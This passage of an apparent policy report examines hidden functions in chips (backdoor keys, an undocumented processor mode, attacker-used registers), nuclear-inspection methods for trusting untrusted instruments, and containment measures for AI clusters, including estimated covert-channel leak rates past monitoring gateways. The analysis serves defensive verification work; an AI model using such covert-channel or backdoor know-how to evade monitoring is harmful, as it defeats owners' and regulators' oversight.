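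### The ProASIC3 key

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA that the American company Actel designed in 2002 and launched in 2005. Actel promised its military and industrial customers that nobody could read their circuit designs back out of the chip. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported that anyone with a secret 128-bit key and access to the chip's test port could copy the customer's design, reprogram the chip or permanently damage it. They found the same hidden function in the other Actel products they analysed.

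Skorobogatov and Woods began with files from Actel's design software. These files contained many of the commands for the chip's test port. The researchers then tried other commands and noted which ones accepted data. One of them required a 128-bit key, which is too long to find by trying every value. But when the chip checked a guess, its power use changed very slightly depending on how much of the guess was right, so they could work out the key piece by piece. This took about a day with their own sensor, and they estimated that it would have taken 2,000 years with standard equipment.

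The case shows that testing may reveal even a trigger that is impossible to guess, if the chip leaks information about partly correct guesses. It also helped that the command that required the key was easy to find, which may not be true of a trigger hidden in the arithmetic units.

Microsemi, which had bought Actel, responded on 31 May 2012 that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* reports that the company acknowledged an internal test facility but said that this was disabled in all shipped devices, and that nobody could enter it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. The denial is less convincing because Microsemi also said it could not confirm or deny the researchers' claims, according to DecryptedTech's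 *Microsemi Responds To Claims Of a Backdoor In Their FPGA Products*. Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface.

Skorobogatov and Woods called the back door deliberate because they found traces of it in Actel's design software. The traces are good evidence that engineers built the function on purpose, but not that they meant to use it against customers. Someone trying to hide a back door would be unlikely to leave references to it in free software. The researchers also had a commercial interest in a dramatic result, because Woods's company, Quo Vadis Labs, owned the measuring technique and offered licences for it. Early press reports blamed China, though the researchers never had.

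### The VIA C3's second instruction set

*GOD MODE unlocked* (Domas, 2018) describes a hidden mode in the VIA C3, a low-power processor used in cash machines, shop tills and industrial equipment. In this mode the chip runs a second set of instructions that ignores the barrier between ordinary programs and the operating system, so any program that can enter the mode can take over the machine. Normally only the operating system can enable the mode, but it was already enabled on some machines. Antivirus software and other defences were useless on those machines, according to Domas in Tom's Hardware's *Hacker Finds Hidden 'God Mode' on Old x86 CPUs*.

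Domas started with patents that hinted at such a mode, then searched for the switch. The processor had about 1,300 control registers. Domas timed how long each took to respond and found 43 that seemed to do something distinctive, with 2,752 bits between them. A second computer flipped the bits one at a time and cut the power whenever the machine froze. After a week and hundreds of reboots, Domas knew which bits were safe to change. Domas switched all of those on and searched for new instructions, using a tool from *Breaking the x86 ISA* (Domas, 2017), an earlier study that had uncovered unknown instructions in other processors. The search found exactly one new instruction, which opened the hidden mode. Seven machines then spent three weeks running random commands to reveal what the second instruction set could do.

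Domas looked for a developer manual but could not find one. VIA Technologies' *VIA C3 Nehemiah Processor Datasheet* (2004) does describe the mode in an appendix. It identifies the switch and the instruction that enters the mode, and warns that programs using the mode can bypass memory checks. The instructions available in the mode are "not documented for general usage", and VIA asks customers with a justified need for them to contact the company.

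VIA had declared the mode about fourteen years before Domas found it, so it was not a hidden capability in the strict sense. The datasheet lists the mode as off by default, with a caution that some versions of the chip may have slightly different defaults. A buyer who read the appendix could have checked the setting on each machine in minutes. On the research's project page, *project:rosenbridge*, Domas concludes that VIA created the mode in good faith and accidentally left it on in some early processors.

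### Unknown registers in Apple's chips

Attackers were the first people known to have used a set of undocumented registers in Apple's phone chips. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that someone had broken into its employees' iPhones, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. Three of its researchers analyzed the attack stage by stage (Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin, 2023). Recent iPhones have a hardware barrier that protects sensitive memory even after an attacker has gained control of the core of the operating system. The attackers got past it by writing to the undocumented registers. The attack worked on five generations of chips, from the A12, released in 2018, to the A16.

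Larin and colleagues searched Apple's firmware, its published source code and the files that list each chip's hardware, and found no reference to these registers. They worked out from the neighbouring addresses that the registers belonged to a processor that manages the GPU. According to Kaspersky, the work was slow because Apple's system is closed. Rebuilding the firmware from source would not have revealed the function, because the firmware never used it. Gu and colleagues faced a similar problem with Nvidia's H100. They could list the register positions that returned a value, but reading a register does not show what happens when someone writes to it.

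The registers were probably meant for debugging. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised that what had looked like a secret checksum was an error-correcting code. This suggested that the registers gave direct access to the chip's cache, a small, fast memory. Nobody has explained publicly how the attackers learned to use the registers. They might have experimented, obtained internal documents or had help from an insider. Russia's security service accused Apple of working with American intelligence but published no evidence, and Apple denied the accusation. Apple blocked access to the registers with a software update, whereas owners of the ProASIC3 could only replace the chip.

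### One key for every access card

Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released the FM11RF08S, a chip for contactless access cards, in 2020. It is compatible with MIFARE Classic, an older and badly broken design from the Dutch company NXP, but has extra defences against copying. In the paper *MIFARE Classic*, Teuwen (2024), of the French security company Quarkslab, found that the chip also has a back door. Teuwen found cards with this chip in hotels in the United States, Europe and India.

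The discovery came from fuzzing, or sending a device unexpected inputs and watching how it responds. The card should have accepted only two login commands, one for each of the owner's keys. It responded to sixteen, and half of them required a key that the owner had not set. Teuwen suspected that the whole card used the same unknown key, which would make the key vulnerable to an attack Teuwen had just developed against reused keys. The attack found the key in about two minutes. The key worked on every FM11RF08S that Teuwen tested, and anyone who has it can recover all the owner's keys after a few minutes with the card.

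Teuwen had samples in 2020 and noticed that the usual attacks failed on them, but did not make them a priority, which partly explains the four-year delay. The previous generation of the card, on sale by 2007, had a similar back door with a different key. Quarkslab (2024) reports that this older key also opens some old cards from NXP and the German company Infineon. The NXP cards date from around 1998 to 2001.

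The European cards weaken the suspicion that China planted the back door to spy on hotel guests. Fudan may have inherited the back door from an older design. But the 2020 card has a new key, so someone at Fudan presumably knew about the back door and chose to keep it, though Teuwen's evidence does not show why.

### Two claims that did not hold up

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had secretly added tiny chips to motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company that now sells many AI servers. Citing 17 unnamed sources, the magazine said the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm hired by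 Supermicro tested its boards and found no malicious hardware.

Bloomberg stood by the report and expanded on it in 2021. The attack was technically possible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins demonstrated a similar one by soldering a two-dollar chip onto a firewall's circuit board. Independent laboratories could settle the question by examining a single altered board, but nobody has publicly produced one in eight years. This is strong evidence against an operation on the scale Bloomberg described, but weaker evidence against a small one aimed at a few customers. The Chinese regulator likewise offered nothing a laboratory could examine to support its accusation against the H20.

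In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced a "backdoor" in the ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip that the Chinese company Espressif had sold since 2016. Tarlogic had found 29 undocumented commands, some of which could read or change the chip's memory. However, normally only software already running on the device could send them, so a stranger could not use them to break in over the radio. Tarlogic soon began calling them a "hidden feature". Espressif said they were for debugging and promised an update to remove access to them.

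Tarlogic was right to report the commands because they were undocumented, but their danger depended on who could use them. The confirmed cases also differ in who can exploit them. Using the ProASIC3 key requires a connection to the chip's test port, while anyone who holds an FM11RF08S card for a few minutes can use its back door.

### Remote access found by buyers

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the electricity grid, and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. Some were cellular radios, which could let someone reach an inverter without passing through the owner's firewall. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, did not identify the manufacturers, and could not determine how many units the experts had examined, so nobody else could check the findings. An undocumented radio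 could be there for spying, for maintenance, or because the maker used the same circuit board in several products.

There was better evidence that someone could switch inverters off from abroad. The same report said that in November 2024 someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Whoever did it may have used an ordinary maintenance connection.

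Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, ran a more informative test in 2025. It took a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into an underground mine, where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics, and that this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely. The Yutong bus's cameras were not connected to the internet, which ruled out one fear about the bus.

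Ruter did not find evidence that Yutong had misused its access. Remote updates are common in modern vehicles, and Yutong said it followed local laws and used the data for maintenance and improvements. Ruter still decided to set stricter security requirements for future purchases and to develop firewalls that would keep control of the buses local. It also planned to delay incoming signals so it could examine updates before they reached a bus. These measures limit what Yutong can do, so Ruter does not have to decide whether to trust the company. A data centre could put a similar gateway in front of its servers, but it would also need to understand the updates it was holding back.

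### What Nvidia learned from closed firmware

A server's baseboard management controller can install firmware and change settings even when the rest of the machine is off, so a hidden function in it could affect every GPU in the server. Nvidia uses these controllers in its own AI systems, including the DGX H100, and gets some of their components from other companies. Its security team examined a widely used firmware package from AMI as a buyer would, without the source code. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for nine of them.

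One flaw let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in. Another had been public knowledge since 2013. After taking over the controller, the team could take over the server's main operating system and turn off secure boot. Some of the findings resemble hidden functions more than ordinary programming mistakes. An undocumented interface let anyone with a login read and change the memory of a running program. The team used it to change a hidden setting and enable a file download feature normally hidden from users. Nothing in Nvidia's account suggests that AMI meant any harm, and AMI worked with the team to fix the problems.

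A skilled customer can evidently learn a lot from machine code alone. Nvidia's team needed only a copy of the firmware, whereas the Huawei evaluation centre had source code and a permanent staff. A foreign buyer could not do the same with the encrypted parts of Nvidia's own GPU firmware. Nvidia's team found 18 flaws, but that number doesn't indicate how many it missed.

### What the record leaves out

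| Product | On sale from | Discovery published | How it came to light | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 | 2005 | 2012 | Scan of the test port and power measurements | Factory testing, which the maker confirmed |
| VIA C3 (Nehemiah) | 2003 | 2018, though in the datasheet by 2004 | Patents and automated fuzzing | Testing and special uses, according to the datasheet |
| Apple A12 to A16 | 2018 | 2023 | Analysis of a real attack | Probably debugging |
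| FM11RF08S | 2020 | 2024 | Fuzzing | Unknown |

The four products had been on sale for four to fifteen years before researchers published their findings. Data centres often replace AI accelerators after about five years, so a function that took as long to find could stay hidden for most of a chip's working life.

People outside the manufacturer made all four discoveries by reverse engineering, and none came from a certification laboratory. This may make certification look worse than it is, because if a laboratory finds an undocumented function before a product goes on sale, the maker can remove it and the public may never hear about it. But certifiers mostly check a product against a list of requirements, while Domas and Teuwen looked for behaviour that no such list covered.

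The four public cases cannot show how common hidden functions are, because nobody knows what fraction outsiders find and publish. Four cases would suggest about 40 hidden functions in total if that fraction is one in ten, but 4,000 if it is one in a thousand. Researchers also seldom publish searches that find nothing (Ruter's result for the VDL bus is a rare exception), so nobody can count how many products they examined to find these four.

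The discovered cases are also unlikely to be typical. Researchers choose targets they can afford and that seem likely to produce interesting results. An access card costs very little, and Domas could let old computers crash hundreds of times, but few independent researchers could afford to risk an H100 that way. Functions with visible commands or a key shared by every unit are also easier to find than a trigger that responds once to a secret number, so the record probably over-represents crude functions and test features. An intelligence agency that found a better-hidden function might use it rather than publish it.

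None of the four cases showed that the maker intended to harm its customers. Engineers clearly built the ProASIC3 and C3 functions on purpose, but both have a plausible use in testing. A purchase contract could avoid the question of motive by banning any undeclared function that can read the owner's data or stop the chip. The ProASIC3's key would have violated such a contract even if Actel used it only in the factory. The C3's hidden mode might not have, because VIA had described it in the datasheet.

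## How nuclear inspectors check equipment they did not build

A contract that bans undeclared functions is only useful if the buyer can check for them. Arms control engineers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. They want an instrument that can confirm an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing how it is made. Both the country that owns the warhead and the country inspecting it have to trust the instrument.

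American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would require (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and each side watched for violations with its own sensors and satellites. Later treaties mainly limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large enough to count. An agreement on warheads in storage would probably require inspectors to measure the warheads themselves. A warhead's gamma rays can help show that it is genuine, but they also reveal secrets of its design.

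### The green light

The usual solution is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that turns a secret measurement into a simple answer. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes one for plutonium from dismantled weapons. Detectors record gamma rays and neutrons from a closed container. Computers inside a shielded enclosure check whether the material has the agreed properties, and the inspectors see only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. If someone opens the enclosure during a measurement, a watchdog circuit shuts the system down and erases the data. The barrier also blocks signals from outside, which makes it harder to activate a hidden function remotely.

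A single light gives inspectors little evidence. In the early 2000s, American hosts showed Russian inspectors a green light to confirm that some weapon components were real. One inspector replied that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery, according to the physicist Alex Glaser in Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019).

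In a warhead inspection, the two sides check the instrument for different things. The host, which owns the warhead, checks that the instrument is safe to use nearby and cannot leak secrets. Engineers call this certification. The monitoring party's check, called authentication, is meant to show that the result is true. Kouzes and Fuller say authentication must establish that the instrument was assembled and works as designed, and that it has no "hidden features" that would let it accept the wrong material. They call such a feature a hidden switch, and warn that functional testing cannot reveal one that responds only to a particular trigger.

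The buyer of a governed AI chip is in the host's position, because the buyer has the secrets.

| | Warhead inspection | Governed AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Who has secrets to protect | The host | The chip's owner |
| Who wants a true reading | The monitoring party | The regulator |
| Who usually supplies the device | The host | A company in the regulator's country |
| Hidden function to look for | A switch that passes a fake warhead | A kill switch, data leak or tracker |

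The buyer is therefore mostly concerned with certification, and the regulator with authentication. Much of the work is the same for both, because each has to understand everything the device can do.

Kouzes and Fuller also describe a confidence scale from 0 to 4, which might suit chip buyers better than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Any monitoring equipment should reach at least level 1, which requires the developer to hand over design information and test results. Level 4 requires a systematic search for covert channels. Even a well-made closed accelerator would probably rate 0, because the buyer receives so little information about its design and testing.

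### Choosing at random

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure that would satisfy both sides:

1. The two sides design the instrument together. Neither may include a "black box", meaning any part that the other does not fully understand.
2. The host examines several identical copies and certifies them.
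3. The monitoring party picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The two sides store the rest under joint seal as spares.
4. The monitoring party takes its own copies apart and compares them with the agreed design.
5. The two sides test the chosen instrument together at the host's facility.
6. They use it on the warhead.

Suppose the host secretly rigs some of ten copies. It succeeds only if the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home only clean ones. If they take home one copy, the host's best plan is to rig five. This succeeds 28 per cent of the time, but half the time the inspectors take home a rigged copy. If they take home four, the host's best plan is to rig two, which gives it an 11 per cent chance of success and a 67 per cent chance of discovery.

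These figures assume that the inspectors recognise any rigged copy they take apart and that nobody swaps the chosen instrument before the inspection. Kouzes and Fuller consider random selection perhaps the most powerful authentication tool. MacArthur and colleagues agree that it can be powerful. However, they caution that it could become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details are not well understood.

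Inspectors can examine a copy of the equipment much more thoroughly at home than during a short visit. They can trace its signals, photograph every board and test it for as long as they like. Kouzes and Fuller also want them to rebuild the software from source with the original tools and confirm that it matches the installed version, a check that Britain later attempted with Huawei.

For mass-market software, Kouzes and Fuller suggest buying another copy anonymously and comparing it with the one in the instrument. A chip buyer could similarly get a few accelerators through an unconnected reseller. The comparison could expose an alteration aimed at that buyer, but not one the maker had put in every chip.

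### The last party with sole control

Anyone who spends time alone with a device can alter it. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* therefore classifies equipment by who last had sole control of it. If the host buys an ordinary commercial detector and keeps it until inspectors arrive, the inspectors should treat it as the host's equipment, whoever made it.

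According to MacArthur and colleagues, the host and the monitoring party will each insist on being the last to examine the equipment privately before a measurement on a warhead. Their procedure gives the host the final examination and uses random selection to compensate the monitoring party.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, required inspectors to send any equipment they supplied 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and kept it in a host-controlled building between uses. A chip buyer could reasonably ask for similar rights to open and examine what the other side has supplied.

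The maker of an AI chip hands sole control to the owner on delivery, and the owner may keep the chip for years. The regulator therefore has reason to worry about tampering, which explains the interest in sealed enclosures. But the maker regains some control with every firmware update.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes dividing control of a single instrument. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secret measurement, and the inspectors supply its firmware. Each side also provides its own output unit, which receives only the non-secret result. Similarly, an AI chip's buyer could write or compile the firmware for a governance module the maker built. The regulator would then have to check the buyer's firmware, but firmware is easier to compare than circuitry.

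Hosts also want to review data before it leaves. *The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues) describes a method that lets the host remove sensitive parts of inspection photographs while inspectors can still confirm that nobody has altered the rest. A data-centre owner could use a similar method to withhold unnecessary fields from a chip's report without being able to change the meter reading.

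Brotz proposes checking a device throughout its development. The parties first agree on a complete list of requirements, and any function missing from the list is forbidden. They then compare the circuit diagram with the requirements, the layout with the diagram, and the finished board with the layout. At each stage they check that the agreed functions are present and that there is "no additional functionality". A chip buyer wants to establish something very similar, but Brotz acknowledges that many of the tools needed for these comparisons do not exist. Brotz suggests having one organisation prepare clean and altered designs for another to test blind, as researchers in Bochum later did with chip layouts.

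### A processor from the 1970s

A device is much easier to check if it does less. *Using Rose and Compass for Authentication* (White, 2009) compares MS-DOS, which fits on a 1.44-megabyte floppy disk, with Windows Vista, which needs 15 gigabytes, about 10,000 times as much space. White's laboratory had also written more than 150 automatic checks for bad programming practices, but these help a person reading the code and do not replace one.

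Designers of information barriers recommend simplicity but have not always achieved it. One American prototype used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Britain and Norway chose a small 8-bit microcontroller and published their software and circuit diagrams, but Glaser thinks even their design became too complex. Glaser told Princeton that "someone will add a bell and a whistle here or there".

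Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a much simpler instrument around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, about a tenth as many as one of Petrie's security blocks. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors.

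The instrument compares an object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 256 channels and merges these into 12 bins. If *M<sub>i</sub>* is the count in bin *i* for the inspected object and *T<sub>i</sub>* is the count in the template, the program calculates

χ² = Σ (*M<sub>i</sub>* − *T<sub>i</sub>*)² / *T<sub>i</sub>*

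over the 12 bins. Similar objects give a small total. Above an agreed limit, the object fails.

Kütt and Glaser used a small cobalt-60 source in place of the genuine warhead, and the same source with a little caesium-137 added as the fake. They measured each one 150 times, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. A measurement would take two to three minutes at the count rate they expect in a real inspection. The program is about 4,000 bytes, or roughly two typed pages, and the design costs about $250 to build.

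The 6502's age is also a reason to trust it, because its designers could not have planted a back door to defeat an instrument conceived forty years later. But a host could put a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser planned to guard against this by confirming the age of the parts or examining the circuit with an X-ray microscope. The 6502's features are about 8 micrometres wide, large enough to see with an ordinary optical microscope once the package is open.

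A switch could also be hidden outside the processor. The prototype contains a ready-made high-voltage module and a commercial chip that converts the detector's pulses into numbers, and either might alter the measurement before it reaches the processor. Kütt and Glaser note that separate, visible components could replace the high-voltage module. They have shown that a very simple computer can do the calculation, but the rest of a complete instrument would need the same scrutiny.

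Small programs are also easier to verify by mathematical proof. Evans (2015), in *Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers*, applied such formal methods to the British and Norwegian project. Whyatt and colleagues are looking for tools that inspectors could learn easily and that suppliers will maintain for a long time, since a treaty may last for decades.

Another approach keeps electronics out of the most sensitive part of the measurement. Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, outlines a zero-knowledge method, so called because inspectors learn only whether the object matches a genuine warhead. The host preloads a detector with the complement of the pattern expected from a genuine warhead. A real warhead fills in the rest, leaving an even result with only random noise. However, the host must prepare the detector and carry out the measurement.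 Peter Marleau of Sandia National Laboratories explains in *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* that it is hard for the monitoring party to trust a process it controls so little.

### Testing with random settings

Inspectors who supply their own instrument have to check whether the host tampered with it while they were away. *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this. Before handing over the instrument, the inspectors run it with a secret series of random settings, some of them unusual, and record the results. When they get it back, they repeat the series and compare the results. Tampering with the software, firmware or hardware may change some of them.

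Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched detector never gives exactly the same result twice. The researchers therefore gave each pair of measurements a score, which should be close to 1 if they differ only by chance. A score above a chosen limit raises an alarm.

The researchers tested the method on a gamma-ray detector connected to a small Linux computer, using a caesium-137 source. Each series consisted of 100 measurements lasting 30 seconds. They then attacked the system in two ways. Both attacks altered a widely used software library but not the measurement program, so a hash of the program would not have exposed either one.

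In the first attack, the host knew the inspection would take place between 2 and 3 p.m. on a Friday. During that hour, the altered library duplicated a tenth of the recorded gamma rays, so a weapon missing a tenth of its nuclear material would look complete. The inspectors' test set the computer's clock to random times between 1 and 4 p.m., and about a third of the measurements fell in the hour of the attack. The second attack did not depend on the clock. It added or removed counts to bring the total closer to an expected value. Random detector settings changed the total, which made the attack's corrections obvious.

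| Attack | Alarm limit | Tampered system | Untouched system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at a set time | 2 | 38 of 100 measurements over the limit | None over the limit |
| Corrects the total count | 4 | 70 of 100 over the limit | One false alarm, perhaps caused by start-up |

The method found both attacks easily, but Vavrek and colleagues had designed the attacks themselves and varied the settings that would expose them. They also raised the second limit to allow for drift in the detector, and acknowledged that this choice was somewhat improvised. A better attack would activate only if it detected plutonium or weapons-grade uranium. A test with caesium would not trigger it, so inspectors might need samples of weapons material. The method would also be less useful on an information barrier, because its red or green light gives inspectors little to compare.

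Nuclear inspectors can guess more easily than chip buyers what might trigger hidden behavior, because a rigged detector has to give false results during an inspection whose time and subject both sides know. A kill switch in a chip could stay inactive for years until it receives a secret number.

The test also requires an early recording from a clean instrument. A chip buyer has no such recording if the maker altered the chip before delivery. The method would be more useful for detecting changes made after delivery. An owner could repeat a series of tests after a repair, and a regulator could repeat them to check whether the owner had interfered with a meter.

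### Thirty years without an accepted system

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that almost thirty years of research had not produced a viable and widely accepted information barrier for warheads. No system had both satisfied a host enough to allow measurements on secret items and given inspectors high confidence in the results. In 2017, the U.S. Department of Energy had described 15 years of joint work with Britain as a basis for developing more advanced equipment. More recently, Vavrek and colleagues called authentication an open problem.

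New START allowed inspectors to use a simpler instrument, a basic neutron counter, mainly to confirm that certain objects on missiles and bombers were not nuclear. They authenticated it largely by checking that it responded to a known source. This was a much easier case because the counter measured little that was secret. The treaty has since expired, and nothing had replaced it as of April 2026, according to Mayhew and colleagues.

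Joint exercises have continued under the Quad, a group made up of the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) describes the group's first exercise, a role-played field inspection. In June 2022 the group tried out inspection equipment at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. A member other than the United States supplied an electronic seal, and the participants studied how the plant's security checks affected the inspectors' confidence in the seal's data.

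NuDiVe, another 2022 exercise, simulated the dismantling of a warhead, according to the University of Hamburg's account. The inspectors were not allowed to handle anything, so the hosts carried out each check at their request. The main aim was to keep a continuous record of where the warhead and its parts were. In NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, the leader of one inspection team said working in person revealed problems nobody had foreseen, such as managing time. Another participant stressed how much trust the process requires. These exercises are good evidence that countries can work out detailed procedures together, but they did not solve the problem of the untrusted instrument.

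### Where AI chips differ

A warhead does not change while inspectors measure it, so they can use a slow instrument. Kütt and Glaser's instrument uses a 6502 processor and takes 50 microseconds to record each gamma ray. But an AI accelerator has to be fast, and an H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as a 6502. An accelerator simple enough to check in the same way would be too slow to sell for training AI models.

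A separate governance module could be much simpler, depending on its job. Checking a signed licence might take a processor like the 6502 several minutes, but that would hardly matter if each licence lasted a week. Counting clock cycles needs little more than a counter. But a module that measures location must reply quickly, because any delay makes the estimate less precise. A module that inspects all the data entering and leaving the accelerator, as flexHEG proposes, would need a powerful processor. A regulator that wants a module simple enough for a rival to check may have to limit it to licences and basic meters.

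Checking the module would still leave the accelerator unexamined. The owner of an AI chip has to run its model on the maker's circuits, whereas a warhead's owner does not have to build the warhead from the inspectors' parts.

Nuclear instruments also report their results differently from chips. An inspector standing beside an instrument can read a light, and a daily pass or fail can carry at most one bit of hidden information a day. A chip that reports over a network normally has to sign its messages, and many signature schemes can carry the hidden messages that Simmons described. Regulators could avoid that risk by sending someone to read a simple display in the data centre, but the visits would cost more and the regulators would have to trust the display's connection to the chip.

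Random selection should be easier for chips in one respect, because a maker that produces hundreds of thousands of accelerators can easily spare a dozen, while a treaty instrument may exist in only a few copies. But taking apart one accelerator and examining every gate could take years. The buyer also uses nearly all the chips it receives, not just one chosen copy, so a few altered chips could do harm even if the inspectors' samples were clean.

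The politics of chip governance are also less favourable. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed. They also expect most agreements to be reciprocal, which discourages a host from abusing its position because it will soon be the inspector. Either side can veto the instrument's design. American export rules give a foreign buyer neither protection. It can refuse to buy the chips, but it has no say in their design and no governed chips of its own in American data centres. An agreement between rival AI powers could restore that balance if each had to accept equipment that the other had helped to design.

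## Systems that do not depend on trusting the chip

An owner who cannot examine every gate of an accelerator can still control what goes into the chip and what leaves the building. Engineers have proposed several systems that assume the chip might have a hidden capability and try to limit the harm it could do. Owners can set up some of these alone, while others need an agreement with the regulator.

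### Containment by the owner

The strictest measure is an air gap, where no cable or radio link connects the cluster to an outside network. Staff carry data in and results out. An isolated chip cannot receive a shutdown command, send out the owner's model or answer a location check. It could still fail on a timer or in response to a pattern in the data it processes.

Owners can test for a timer set to a certain date by moving the clock forward on a few machines and seeing whether their chips keep working, since a GPU normally gets the date from its host computer. If a timer counts operations instead, the chips that have run longest will probably fail first, which gives some warning. A trigger in the data is harder to anticipate. Spare computing capacity from another supplier would help in every case.

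A company that rents out chips or serves a model to the public cannot cut the connection entirely. Nvidia's November 2026 rule would also prevent a foreign neocloud from doing so, because Fleet Intelligence has to send readings to Nvidia's servers.

For some traffic, it may be enough to use a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. Cankaya describes an optical version in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Only the sending end has a laser, and only the receiving end has a light detector. The owner can also monitor the fibre for any signal travelling the wrong way. A diode pointing inwards stops leaks but could deliver a shutdown command, while one pointing outwards blocks such commands but could leak data.

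Two-way traffic can pass through a gateway that rewrites it. Security researchers call this an active warden, after the warden who reads prisoners' letters in Simmons's puzzle, though an active warden also alters them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a whole data centre. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could choose freely, sets padding to zero, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals less. It is meant to stop an owner from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work, but it would also restrict a leak planned by the chip's maker.

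Cankaya and colleagues estimated how fast data could still leak from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The leak times in the table follow from their rates.

| Remaining route | Estimated maximum | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small choices in the AI model's answers | 40 million bits a second | Under 0.01 milliseconds | 2.3 days |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | 1,900 bits a second | 0.13 seconds | 130 years |
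| Faked hardware failures | 1,250 bits a day | 5 hours | 18 million years |

The first row is a worst case in which the attacker controls every answer from a fully used cluster. Someone working for the attacker would also have to receive those answers. But the figure assumes that a checker re-runs the work and catches larger deviations, so a gateway without that check would let more data leak. Fixing the number and order of packets on each connection would remove most of the leak in the second row.

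A cap on outgoing bandwidth is cruder because it applies regardless of what the traffic contains, but it slows the theft of large files. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that the AI developer Anthropic already uses such limits to protect its models.

A chip might also signal by radio or through the power lines, which Cankaya considers the highest-capacity routes around a gateway. Metal enclosures and power filters weaken these signals, and jamming hides them in noise. Cankaya thinks reducing such leaks to less than a kilobit per second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but an encryption key would take a quarter of a second. Owners should therefore change keys often and keep even encrypted copies of a model away from outsiders.

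| Measure | Kill switch | Data leak | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Stops network commands, but not timers or triggers in data | Stops leaks over the network | Stops location checks over the network |
| Inward diode | Lets commands in | Stops leaks through the link | Stops replies through the link |
| Outward diode | Stops commands through the link | Leaves the link open to leaks | Stops challenges, but the chip can still identify itself |
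| Rewriting gateway | Stops commands hidden in headers, but not in permitted data | Slows leaks | Makes timed replies less precise |
| Shielding and power filters | Weaken radio and power-line commands | Weaken radio and power-line signals | Weaken satellite and radio signals |

Containment can also interfere with declared mechanisms, since a location check needs a fast reply and a licence request has to be sent outside the building. The contract would have to specify which containment measures the owner may use.

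### Moving the mechanism off the accelerator

A regulator could put the governance mechanism in a separate device and leave the accelerator unchanged. Harack, Trager and colleagues favour this approach for new mechanisms in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, at least without destroying it. A separate monitoring device can use older manufacturing technology, and rival governments could supervise its production together. Harack and colleagues think such devices might be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas chips with new built-in mechanisms would take several years to make up a meaningful share of those in use.

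The device could be simple. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* suggests adding a small controller to the circuit board to hash each set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) sent to the accelerator. A huge number of different sets would suggest that the owner was training a model, and a few thousand would suggest only running finished ones.

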